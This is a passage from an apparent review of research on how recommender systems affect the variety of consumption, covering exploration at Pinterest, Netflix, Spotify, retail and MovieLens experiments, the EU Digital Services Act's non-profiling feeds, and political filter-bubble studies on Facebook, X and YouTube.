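Much of the improvement therefore came from changes that would also help a greedy ranker. This fits the Netflix result, in which better predictions alone moved viewing away from superstar titles. The figures don't allow a fair comparison of the methods, though, because the changes came at different times and each built on the earlier ones. The features may also have been more effective because the separate index supplied new pins to rank.

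Since 2024, the whole system has increased how often users see new pins by 350%. The number of new pins that collected enough positive responses within 28 days was 41% higher in 2025 than in 2024. Gudmundsson and colleagues say that exploration reduces engagement in the short term, that every launch had to keep this loss within strict limits, and that better retention outweighs it in the long run. They do not say how large the loss was.

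### How creators respond

A recommender that discovers more new work could also encourage people to produce more of it. In Google's experiment with reserved positions, the gap between the treatment and control groups kept widening. Su and colleagues traced this to creators in the treatment group, who made more videos that later succeeded. They give no figures and leave the reasons to later research.

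Facebook measured creators' response more directly by picking 2% of them at random and showing their posts to more of their followers, as described in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The experiments at Snap and Kwai also recorded what creators did.

| Experiment | What creators received | What they did |
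|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Lada and colleagues) | 26% more likes and 9% more comments | Posted 0.19% more |
| Snap, 10% of viewers and creators (Shen and colleagues) | 32% less viewing time on exploratory videos | Submitted 2.4% less |
| Snap, 2% of viewers and creators (Shen and colleagues) | 46% less viewing time on exploratory videos | Submitted 3.6% less |
| Kwai (Chen and colleagues) | About 25% more new videos reaching 1,000 showings | 2.9% more creators posted on a given day, after three weeks |

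In every case, creators responded in the expected direction, but much less than proportionally. The response was weakest at Facebook, perhaps because the experiment boosted posts only to people who already followed the producer. Someone whose first video reaches nobody may respond more to a little attention than someone who runs a page with a regular audience.

Producers also differed widely in how they responded. When Facebook's researchers divided them by the characteristic that best predicted their response, one group increased its posting by about 1.5% and the other by about 0.1%, although the margin of error for the first group was more than a percentage point. Facebook used such predictions to favour producers who were likely to post more in return. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports that a similar approach at LinkedIn, which steered more feedback to creators, benefited hundreds of thousands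 of them without making the feed worse for readers.

Pinterest reports the largest change, a 99% rise between 2024 and 2025 in the number of content providers whose share of engagement passed a set level. Because the figure compares two years rather than randomly chosen groups, it includes the effects of new merchants, new products and everything else that changed at Pinterest.

Most of these figures count posts or active creators and do not measure quality. They also cover short periods. In the models of producers who quit, people give up after a long time without an audience, and a three-week experiment would still count many of them as active.

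## What deployed recommenders do to variety

The experiments in the last section measured what happens when a platform recommends unknown items. Most arguments about recommenders concern the broader question of whether existing systems make consumption more or less varied. The answer depends on the alternative, which could be a popularity chart, an older personalised system, random picks or no recommendations.

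### Replacing Netflix's recommender

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated what three such switches would do at Netflix. It used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 films and series.

To separate the recommender's influence from what people would have watched anyway, the researchers used a model in which each user picks one title a day, or nothing. The probability of picking title j is

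P(j) = exp(matchⱼ + bonusⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(matchₖ + bonusₖ))

The match is how well the title suits the user's taste, which the model infers from everything the user has watched. The bonus applies only if Netflix recommends the title and depends on the title's position on the home page. The 1 stands for watching nothing.

Suppose there are only two titles, each with an exp(match) of 0.5, and watching nothing has a weight of 1. Without recommendations, the user picks each title with a probability of 0.5/2 = 25%. If a recommendation triples the first title's 0.5 to 1.5, its probability rises to 1.5/3 = 50%. The other title's probability falls to 17%, and the chance of watching nothing falls from 50% to 33%. One-third of the recommended title's gain comes from the other title, and two-thirds comes from times when the user would have watched nothing.

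To estimate the bonus, the researchers used cases in which Netflix recommended a title to one person but not to another with similar tastes. Such cases exist because Netflix's recommender is partly random. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight treatment groups of about a million users each. For each group, Netflix showed more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows, and fewer of the rest. The researchers measured how much of the viewing lost by the less visible titles went to each promoted show. If those titles lost 100 views and one promoted show gained 10, that show's share would be 10%. The model's predicted shares had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shares.

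Zielnicki and colleagues used the model to simulate replacing the current recommendations with the same number of different ones. They defined engagement as the probability that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Engagement | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity list | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |

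Matrix factorisation personalises recommendations using the user and item vectors described above. Netflix used a system of this type about ten years earlier.

Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. If this number were 100 under the current system, it would be 70 under the popularity list, 73 under matrix factorisation and 103 under random recommendations.

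The popularity list is a chart, matrix factorisation is a personalised ranker that never explores, and the current system is a personalised ranker with some exploration. The current system also makes much better predictions than matrix factorisation, so exploration does not explain the whole difference between their results. The researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so a carefully built older system might have done better than the table suggests.

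### Why the Gini coefficient barely moves

In the table, a popularity list raises the HHI by 42.5% but leaves the Gini coefficient almost unchanged. This can happen when one hit takes views from other hits. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 titles, of which ten hits get 8% of views each and the other 990 share the remaining 20% equally. The Gini is 0.790 and the HHI is 0.064. If one hit grows to 26% and the other nine shrink to 6% each, the HHI rises by 56%, to 0.100, but the Gini rises only to 0.792.

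The Gini compares every title with every other, and only 45 of the 499,500 pairs in this catalogue consist of two hits, so a large shift in viewing among hits hardly changes it. The HHI squares each share, so it depends almost entirely on the largest titles. On a service where a few titles dominate and thousands have tiny audiences, the Gini is already high and has little room to rise.

The HHI is a better measure than the Gini of whether viewing is concentrated on a few hits. Neither can establish whether obscure titles have a fair chance, because such titles barely affect the HHI, and the Gini changes little even if a few of them find an audience. The discoverable corpus count by Google's engineers is better suited to that question.

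### How far to trust the simulation

In the simulated switch, users keep the viewing histories they built up under the current system, and the popularity list does not change in response to the views it produces. In a real switch, each week's most-watched titles would make up the next week's list, and the simulations of the feedback loop suggest that this would concentrate viewing further. But viewers bored with the list might also search more, which could spread viewing out again. The study does not estimate either effect, so its figures are not forecasts of Netflix viewing a year after a switch.

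The model also has to extrapolate to predict the effect of replacing the whole system, because that would be a far larger change than the experiment that confirmed its predictions, which changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. The model assumes that a recommendation in a given place adds the same bonus for everyone. Zielnicki and colleagues think they probably underestimate the loss of engagement, because people would come to trust a worse recommender less.

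Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and had a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. They compared Netflix's recommender with alternatives that few would expect to beat it. The results are still worth considering, especially as the experiment supports the model, but independent researchers might have included a stronger alternative, such as a modern recommender designed to spread viewing across more titles.

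### Which titles gain from recommendations

Random recommendations spread viewing only slightly more evenly than the current system does. A likely reason is that most random titles don't suit the people who see them, so viewers watch what they would have picked anyway, which includes many hits.

To measure how much it matters who receives a recommendation, Zielnicki and colleagues compared a typical Netflix user who is not recommended a title with a user who is recommended it because Netflix expects them to like it. The second user is much more likely to watch. Of this difference, 51.3% arises because such users would be more interested in the title even without the recommendation. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation has on anyone, and the remaining 41.9% is the extra effect it has on the people Netflix chose.

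For example, suppose 0.1% of typical users would watch a title on a given day, and recommending it to all of them would triple this to 0.3%. With the shares above, about 1.6% of the users Netflix chose to show the recommendation would watch the title without it, and 3.0% would watch with it. The recommendation therefore causes slightly less than half of their viewing of the title.

Moderately popular titles gained most from this targeting. Hits appeal to so many people that it matters less who sees the recommendation, and the least popular titles may be too specialised for Netflix to target well. This agrees with the other Netflix experiment, in which better predictions moved viewing from hits to moderately popular titles. It fits less well with Chris Anderson's idea of the long tail, in which the most obscure products would benefit.

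### Personal podcasts against popular ones

The Netflix model predicts that personal recommendations spread consumption more widely than a popularity list does. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison on real users. The experiment covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never listened to a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, a row near the top of the home page offered each of them ten podcasts to try. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a neural network had picked using each user's music listening and demographic details.

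Personal recommendations raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. They also spread listening over more podcasts. Among the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, the Gini coefficient was 0.692 in the control group and 0.642 in the treatment group.

Each listener's choices, however, became less varied. The researchers measured this using Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime, and a formula called Shannon entropy:

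entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

where s is the share of a person's listening in each category. Someone who listens only to comedy has an entropy of 0, and someone who divides their time equally between comedy and sport has an entropy of 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personal recommendations. Listeners also differed more from one another. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories lay from the average mix rose by 6%.

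Individual and collective diversity therefore moved in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of the jazz and metal listeners. But the evidence on individual diversity is weaker than the evidence on the Gini, because the two groups of listeners were not strictly comparable. 36% more people tried a podcast with personal recommendations, and these extra listeners may have had narrower interests. Average entropy is 21% *higher* with personal recommendations if the calculation includes everyone and assigns an entropy of 0 to people who heard no podcasts.

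To deal with this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened to a podcast whichever group they were in. Their entropy also fell, by 0.07. The estimate depends on identifying these people from their age, gender and length of time on Spotify, which are rather crude indicators.

The category labels may also explain part of the fall in entropy. A podcast can have several labels, and Spotify's data split each stream equally among them. A person who hears one podcast labelled comedy, education, family and stories has an entropy of 1.39, while a person who hears one labelled only comedy has an entropy of 0. If popular podcasts tended to have more labels, entropy would have been higher in the control group even if everyone had heard exactly one podcast. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the fall came from this. The row also disappeared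 as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast, so the experiment mostly tested how people started listening to podcasts.

The narrowing extended slightly beyond the recommendations. Entropy fell by 17.7% for podcasts that people started from the home page and by 3.3% for those they found elsewhere in the app. After the trial ended, the effects quickly shrank or disappeared. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues infer that people returned to their usual habits and that a company could therefore correct a recommender that had an unwanted effect on variety.

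Luo and colleagues studied a sleep-reminder campaign whose effects lasted for weeks. The platform's recommender learned from how people responded, whereas Spotify fixed both sets of recommendations before its trial began. Two weeks of narrower recommendations do not seem to change people's tastes much, but Spotify's trial could not show what would happen if a recommender kept retraining on people's responses.

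### Recommendations against none

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports nearly the opposite result from a two-week experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer in August 2013. The experiment included 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About three-quarters of the users saw no recommendations. The rest saw a panel on each product page, which showed either what people who bought the product had also bought or what people who viewed it had also viewed.

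Both panels made views and purchases more concentrated. With the panel based on purchases, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.81 for toys and from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products, but did not change for clothing. Concentration rose by a statistically significant amount in seven of the shop's 16 departments and did not fall significantly in any. These figures measure concentration across types of product, such as speakers or desktop computers. Across individual products, concentration rose significantly in every department.

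The panel based on purchases had a larger overall effect than the one based on views, possibly because it had far fewer products to recommend. During the two weeks, users viewed all 82,290 products but bought only 12,976, and a rule based on joint purchases cannot recommend something that nobody has bought. Lee and Hosanagar suggest two other reasons: purchases may be a better guide to what suits people, or shoppers may find "also bought" more persuasive than "also viewed".

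Individual diversity did not change consistently, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a change. Most buyers bought only one item. The researchers also calculated each person's Gini over all products, including those the person did not buy. With 1,000 types of product, someone who buys one type has a Gini of 0.999, and someone who buys two types equally has one of 0.998. The averages in all three groups were therefore almost identical.

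With the panel based on purchases, shoppers bought more types of product together. But they tended to add the same types, so the five most popular types rose from 10.0% of purchases to 14.5%. Among films, individual diversity rose and collective diversity fell, both significantly. This is the diversity paradox that Fleder and Hosanagar had found in their simulation.

Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products sold more with recommendations, although their market share fell. This would mean that recommenders help small producers, but less than they help large ones. However, some of the study's other figures cast doubt on the increase in sales. In the panel based on purchases, the most popular quarter of product types increased its share of purchases from 81.5% to 84.0%, so the share of the rest fell from 18.5% to 16.0%. Total purchases per user rose by only about 5%, so by this calculation,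 sales of the less popular three-quarters fell by about 9%.

### How the comparison changes the answer

The results of the Spotify and retail experiments seem to conflict on whether personal recommendations concentrate consumption. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in diversity measures, algorithms and settings may explain this. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient rose at the retailer and fell at Spotify. The experiments also differed in what the control group saw, as the table shows.

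| Service | Personalised or product-based recommendations compared with | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix (simulated) | Popularity list | Not measured | Higher |
| Spotify podcasts | Popularity list for people of the same age, gender and country | Probably lower | Higher |
| Canadian retailer | No recommendations | No consistent change | Lower |
| Netflix (simulated) | Random titles | Not measured | Slightly lower |

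These results are consistent if ordinary recommenders concentrate consumption less than a popularity chart does but more than having no recommendations does. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation produced the same order. Someone who cites Spotify to show that recommenders help small producers and someone who cites the retailer to show the opposite may both be right.

The fairest comparison for a recommender is not obvious. Lee and Hosanagar rejected a list of popular products as a baseline because shoppers on a product page would find most of it irrelevant, and they knew of no retailer that used one there. On a streaming service's home page, though, a popularity list is a realistic alternative. Showing no recommendations is less plausible there, because some titles have to appear on the first screen and arranging them is itself a kind of recommendation.

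Human selection is another alternative. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's histories on a music streaming platform with the playlists of popular French radio stations. The stations repeated songs more than listeners did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. The platform's algorithms and its human editors could push listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. Holtz and colleagues describe an experiment on a news website by Claussen, Peukert and Sen in which personalisation made each reader's choices less varied, even in parts of the site that were not personalised.

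The recommender in Spotify's trial was designed only to get people to listen to podcasts. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) write in *What Is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* that commercial recommenders typically include algorithms that add variety, while simpler ones may not. A finished product might therefore narrow each person's listening less than the trial suggests.

Neither experiment compared a recommender that explores with one that doesn't, and neither gave a feedback loop much time to develop. Spotify's recommendations stayed fixed. The retailer recalculated its recommendations every three days, but it used data from the whole site, where most people saw no panel. The concentration at the retailer therefore mostly reflects the immediate effect of recommendations. If a feedback loop adds to this over months or years, the added effect would not show up in these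 experiments.

### How often a recommendation changes a choice

Researchers who simulate recommenders have to assume how often a recommendation changes someone's choice. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, reports one of the few direct measurements. It comes from an experiment that followed more than 1,000 MovieLens users for six months. MovieLens is non-commercial and does not show films itself, so it has no reason to promote one film over another.

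For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the system rated most suitable and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. It did not recommend films in the second, but it asked the user in surveys how good they expected some of them to be, which brought those films to their attention. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third. All three groups suited the user equally well on average, so any difference in viewing came from what the site did.

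Users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those they were only asked about and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. A recommendation therefore had a much larger effect than simply reminding people that a film existed. It also raised the chance that they would open the film's page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction.

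Among MovieLens users, about 60% of the viewing of recommendable films would not have happened without the recommendations. In the Netflix example, the corresponding figure was slightly less than half. The services are very different, and MovieLens attracts people who care enough about films to rate them, but both results suggest that recommendations strongly influence what people watch without fully determining it. Simulations in which users choose only from what the system recommends probably exaggerate the speed of the feedback loop.

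In the experiment, people learned something about similar films from watching a film, but not from only having it recommended to them. This supports the assumption behind the model in which users narrow their viewing by themselves. The experiment did not measure whether the variety of viewing changed.

### Users who follow recommendations and users who don't

Long-term records can cover years rather than weeks, but the users in them decide whether to follow recommendations. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) used such records from MovieLens in *Exploring the filter bubble*. They used the tags that users had given films, such as "dark comedy", to measure how similar the films were, and compared users who watched recommended films with users who ignored the recommendations.

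Nguyen and colleagues found that the films a recommender system suggested became slightly more similar over time. But people who followed the recommendations narrowed their viewing less than people who didn't, and rated the films they watched more highly. If recommendations were the main cause of narrowing, the people who followed them should have narrowed their viewing more.

Self-selection makes it difficult to measure how recommendations affect variety. Suppose adventurous people watch films from ten genres a year and like to follow recommendations, while cautious people watch five and ignore them. Recommendations would then seem to add five genres even if they had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues partly dealt with this by also comparing each group with itself, at the beginning and end of its members' rating histories, as GroupLens' *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*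 explains. This accounts for groups that start at different levels, but not for the possibility that adventurous people would have kept up their variety for longer anyway.

A similar study of music reached a less favourable conclusion. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the songs each person played were to one another. The songs people played through algorithmic recommendations were less diverse than those they chose for themselves. People whose listening became more diverse over time also moved away from recommendations.

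Self-selection could explain this too, but in the other direction. Someone who wants more of the same may let the algorithm choose, while someone who has just discovered Brazilian music may search for it. Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which algorithmic recommendations worked better for people with less diverse tastes, which makes this explanation more plausible. Such people have more reason to rely on recommendations, so using them and listening narrowly would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

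Anderson and colleagues also found that people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to become paying subscribers. Zielnicki and colleagues cite this study when they argue that diversity is valuable to Netflix. The correlation doesn't establish that variety keeps customers, because keen music fans may both listen widely and pay for a subscription. To test whether it does, a company would have to increase variety for a random group and see whether they stayed longer than other users.

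### Whether users want more variety

For *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) asked 17 active MovieLens users whether narrow recommendations bothered them. Of the 16 who discussed the subject, 12 felt that the site had at some point "pigeonholed" them by suggesting films too similar to what they had already seen. But of the ten who gave an opinion on this, six were neutral and only one called it a bad experience. Narrow suggestions can save time for someone who knows what kind of film they want.

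At the same time, ten of the 17 wanted the site to suggest different films that they had never heard of but would enjoy. The researchers therefore built two additions to the home page. One was a row of broader recommendations that still reflected the user's taste. The other added a slider with five levels of diversity. They then ran a field experiment comparing people who had varied past ratings with people who did not.

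Sun and colleagues found that access to broader recommendations improved engagement and satisfaction. The control people had and the design they preferred predicted their satisfaction better than how varied their viewing had been. The participants were MovieLens users, who are unusually interested in films, and had logged in at least 12 times in a year, so they may have been more willing than most people to adjust a slider. Even so, the result suggests a platform can offer variety to people who want it without imposing it on everyone.

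### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives people one choice of this kind. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one option for each recommender that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Platforms can choose what to show instead, such as posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, or a list of whatever is popular. When the rule began to apply in August 2023, TikTok announced that people who turned personalisation off would see videos popular in their area and around the world.

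The Netflix simulation suggests that using a popularity list as the alternative would concentrate attention. The Spotify experiment suggests the same with real users, but may understate the effect because its popularity lists were different for each combination of gender, age group and country. Choosing podcasts on that basis would probably count as profiling, and a list without profiling would have to be the same for larger groups of people.

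An optional popularity list could concentrate attention substantially only if many people chose it or the platform made it the default. In the simulation, Netflix's HHI rose by 42.5% when the list replaced every user's recommendations. If such a list accounted for only 5% of a platform's views, and the people who chose it behaved like the average simulated user, the HHI would rise by at most 5% × 42.5%, or about 2%.

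Netflix is also an imperfect guide to the platforms that the law covers. Article 38 does not apply to Netflix, because the law defines online platforms as services that distribute what their users post or sell. A video platform may have billions of items, compared with Netflix's 7,000, so a single list could leave out a far larger share of them. But if that list changes every hour, many videos could reach the top, whereas a hit series may stay on Netflix's list for weeks. A direct test would randomly assign people to a feed with or without profiling, then compare how concentrated views are and how often the most-viewed videos change.

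The same list might increase variety for the individual. In Spotify's trial, people who saw popular podcasts seemed to listen to a wider mix of categories than people who saw personal recommendations. Someone who turns off profiling to escape a filter bubble may therefore escape it, while adding to the audience of items that are already popular. People may also value being able to turn off profiling simply because they do not want a company to use their data.

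A platform could reduce the concentration without going back to profiling. It could rank items by the share of viewers who respond well rather than by total views, and reserve some places for new items. This kind of exploration needs data about how people respond to each item, but not a record of each person's interests.

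## Evidence on political filter bubbles

The studies of films, podcasts and shopping measured variety in genres and products. Pariser worried more about public life, and feared that personalisation would show people mainly the views they already hold. That fear raises three questions. Do feeds narrow the range of views people see? If so, is this because of the algorithm or because of the friends and channels users choose? And does a narrower feed change anyone's opinions? People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

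### A count of studies that mostly assume a bubble

Areeb and colleagues collected research published since 2012 and concluded that filter bubbles exist in recommender systems. Their table lists 31 studies as supporting the existence of filter bubbles and two as opposing it. But 27 of the 31 assumed that bubbles exist, then proposed a remedy or developed some other idea. Of the six studies that tested for a bubble, four found one and two did not.

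The selection rules explain much of the imbalance. The reviewers kept 34 of 312 papers. A paper could qualify by proposing a solution to filter bubbles, and the reviewers excluded papers that did not comment on whether bubbles exist. Researchers who doubt that bubbles exist rarely propose solutions to them, so these rules favoured papers that say they do. One paper classed as accepting filter bubbles found that recommendations can weaken them. The totals are also inconsistent. The table adds up to 33 studies, while the text counts 29 that accept a bubble, two that reject it and five that take no position, which makes 36.

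The studies also use the term for different things, and none of them provides evidence about political views. The review defines a bubble as isolation from "diverse opinions or materials", which includes a shopper who sees only one kind of product. Of the four studies that found evidence of a bubble, two used data from online shopping, one used film ratings, and one examined programme recommendations on a web television service. Of the two that did not, one tested whether customers of a music service became more alike, and the other tested whether pleasant surprises made recommendations more satisfying.

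### How one-sided feeds are

Much better data on politics come from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what active adult users in the US saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. Facebook's classifier placed each user on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and scored pages and groups by their audiences. The researchers treated sources at 0.4 or below as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

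The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most feeds leaned towards the user's own side, but few excluded everything else. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. The labels apply to sources, not posts, so holiday photos from a conservative user's conservative cousin count as posts from a like-minded source.

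### Algorithm or choice

A one-sided Facebook feed may simply reflect the friends, pages and groups a user has chosen. Researchers can test whether the algorithm also contributes by replacing its ranking with a chronological list. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, did this for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the algorithm had been narrowing their exposure somewhat. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, summarise the Facebook evidence as showing that personalisation accounts for part of the like-minded content, but not most of it.

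On X, by contrast, the algorithm seems to have slightly increased the exposure to conservative posts of Democrats who followed mostly like-minded accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension in 2023 to collect the first 100 posts that each user would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed of accounts they followed. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. For Republicans and independents together, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm also promoted political activists, and for both groups it favoured activists on the user's own side.

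A political filter bubble requires an algorithm to favour the left for left-wing users and the right for right-wing ones, rather than one side for everybody. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running experiment in which Twitter, now X, kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. According to the summary of this study in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the algorithm boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified users in extreme groups. A smaller study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), found something closer to a bubble, with the algorithm raising the visibility of far-left friends by 21.8% for far-left participants. However, the study had only 51 far-left participants, and the margin of error runs from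 5% to 43%.

Liu and colleagues review mixed evidence from YouTube. People often reach political videos through links on other websites. In one study, automated accounts copied the histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier extremist viewing. In another study, the recommendations steered right-wing automated accounts towards extreme material.

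Researchers cannot completely separate the algorithm's influence from users' choices, because recommendations affect whom people choose to follow. Gauthier and colleagues switched some people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. These people became more likely to follow conservative activists, and by the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched. Because the accounts people follow partly reflect past recommendations, researchers who use the chronological feed as a baseline can attribute some of the algorithm's influence to the user.

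### Experiments that made feeds more or less one-sided

For their YouTube experiments, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and offered real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four, all taken from YouTube's network of recommendations. A balanced version offered two videos on each side of the issue. A slanted version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not. People with liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes. They answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

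The slanted version changed what people watched. Random picks would have matched the opening video's side 75% of the time on the first choice. Anyone who picked the one video from the other side would then have been offered three from that side, so the figure would have fallen to 62.5% on the second choice and 53% by the fourth. The average would have been about 62%, 12 points higher than in the balanced version. The actual gap between versions was 12 points for conservatives and 6 for liberals. Participants' own choices also mattered, since in both versions the share of videos that conservatives and liberals watched from their own side was 4 to 5 points higher than random picks would have produced.

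Participants' opinions hardly changed. The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted version produced a significant shift in only two groups, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In a fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and their opinions did not differ by whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

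The four experiments recruited 8,883 people, although the final analysis of the first three used 6,044 after exclusions. These samples are large enough for the results to cast doubt on the idea that a short session of one-sided recommendations radicalises the average viewer. However, the recommendations did not draw on participants' own viewing histories, and both issues were familiar, so many people had already made up their minds about them.

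The experiments on Facebook lasted longer and used people's real feeds. From late September to late December 2020, Nyhan and colleagues lowered the rank of everything from like-minded sources for a random half of 23,377 users. Like-minded sources then made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Less than half of the freed space went to opposing sources, and the rest to sources that leaned neither way. Users in the treatment group were more likely than those in the control group to respond to the like-minded posts they did see.

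None of the eight main measures of political attitudes, which included dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Guess and colleagues likewise found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge after three months of chronological feeds, although people spent much less time on the platforms. Another experiment in the same project removed most reshared posts. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, people then saw less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised.

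Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the control group in the experiment by Guess and colleagues used an unusual version of Facebook's algorithm. During the experiment, Facebook's owner Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed, designed to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in an overlapping period, so the emergency changes may explain much of the difference between the feeds and may also have affected some of the other results.

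### Turning the algorithm on

These Facebook experiments all took something away from people who had already used the algorithm, often for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested adding the algorithm for people who had not been using it. They paid active American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

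For the 3,759 people in this larger group, turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which agrees with the Facebook results. But among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, turning it on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

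The accounts that people newly followed may explain the difference. If the algorithm shows someone an activist's posts and they follow that activist, they will keep seeing the posts after the algorithm is turned off. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off would then find no effect, even if the algorithm had changed people's views earlier. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a wish for control, and respond differently as a result.

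The result only partly fits the idea of a filter bubble. Views shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to the extra conservative posts, and barely changed among Democrats. The algorithm seems to have changed views by showing everyone more conservative posts, rather than by showing each side mostly opinions it already held.

The tone of political posts may matter more than whether people agree with them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. In one, the researchers pushed down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point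 scale. In the other, they showed participants more of these posts, and those feelings cooled by 2.5 points. Both estimates have wide margins of error that nearly reach zero. But the effects are notable for a single week, since the researchers calculate that American partisans took about three years to grow that much colder towards each other.

### Posts that people argue with

Platforms count replies when choosing what to show, and people reply to posts that annoy them, so feeds may not confirm users' views as much as they would tend to if they exploited only what people like. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates which values make a post from a followed account more likely to appear in a user's "For You" feed. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values,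 such as tradition, caring and security. A browser extension collected the users' "For You" feeds and recent posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed.

They compared the results with each person's own values by rank correlation. The figure is 1 if two rankings of the 19 values are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For posts from followed accounts, the average was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For the values that the feed promoted, it was −0.15. From the posts of accounts that users had chosen, the algorithm tended to pick those that fitted users' values less well. The tendency was weak on average and differed by party:

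| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Democrats on X see many posts that clash with their values and reply to some of them. The algorithm weights replies heavily, so it shows these users more such posts, which draw more replies.

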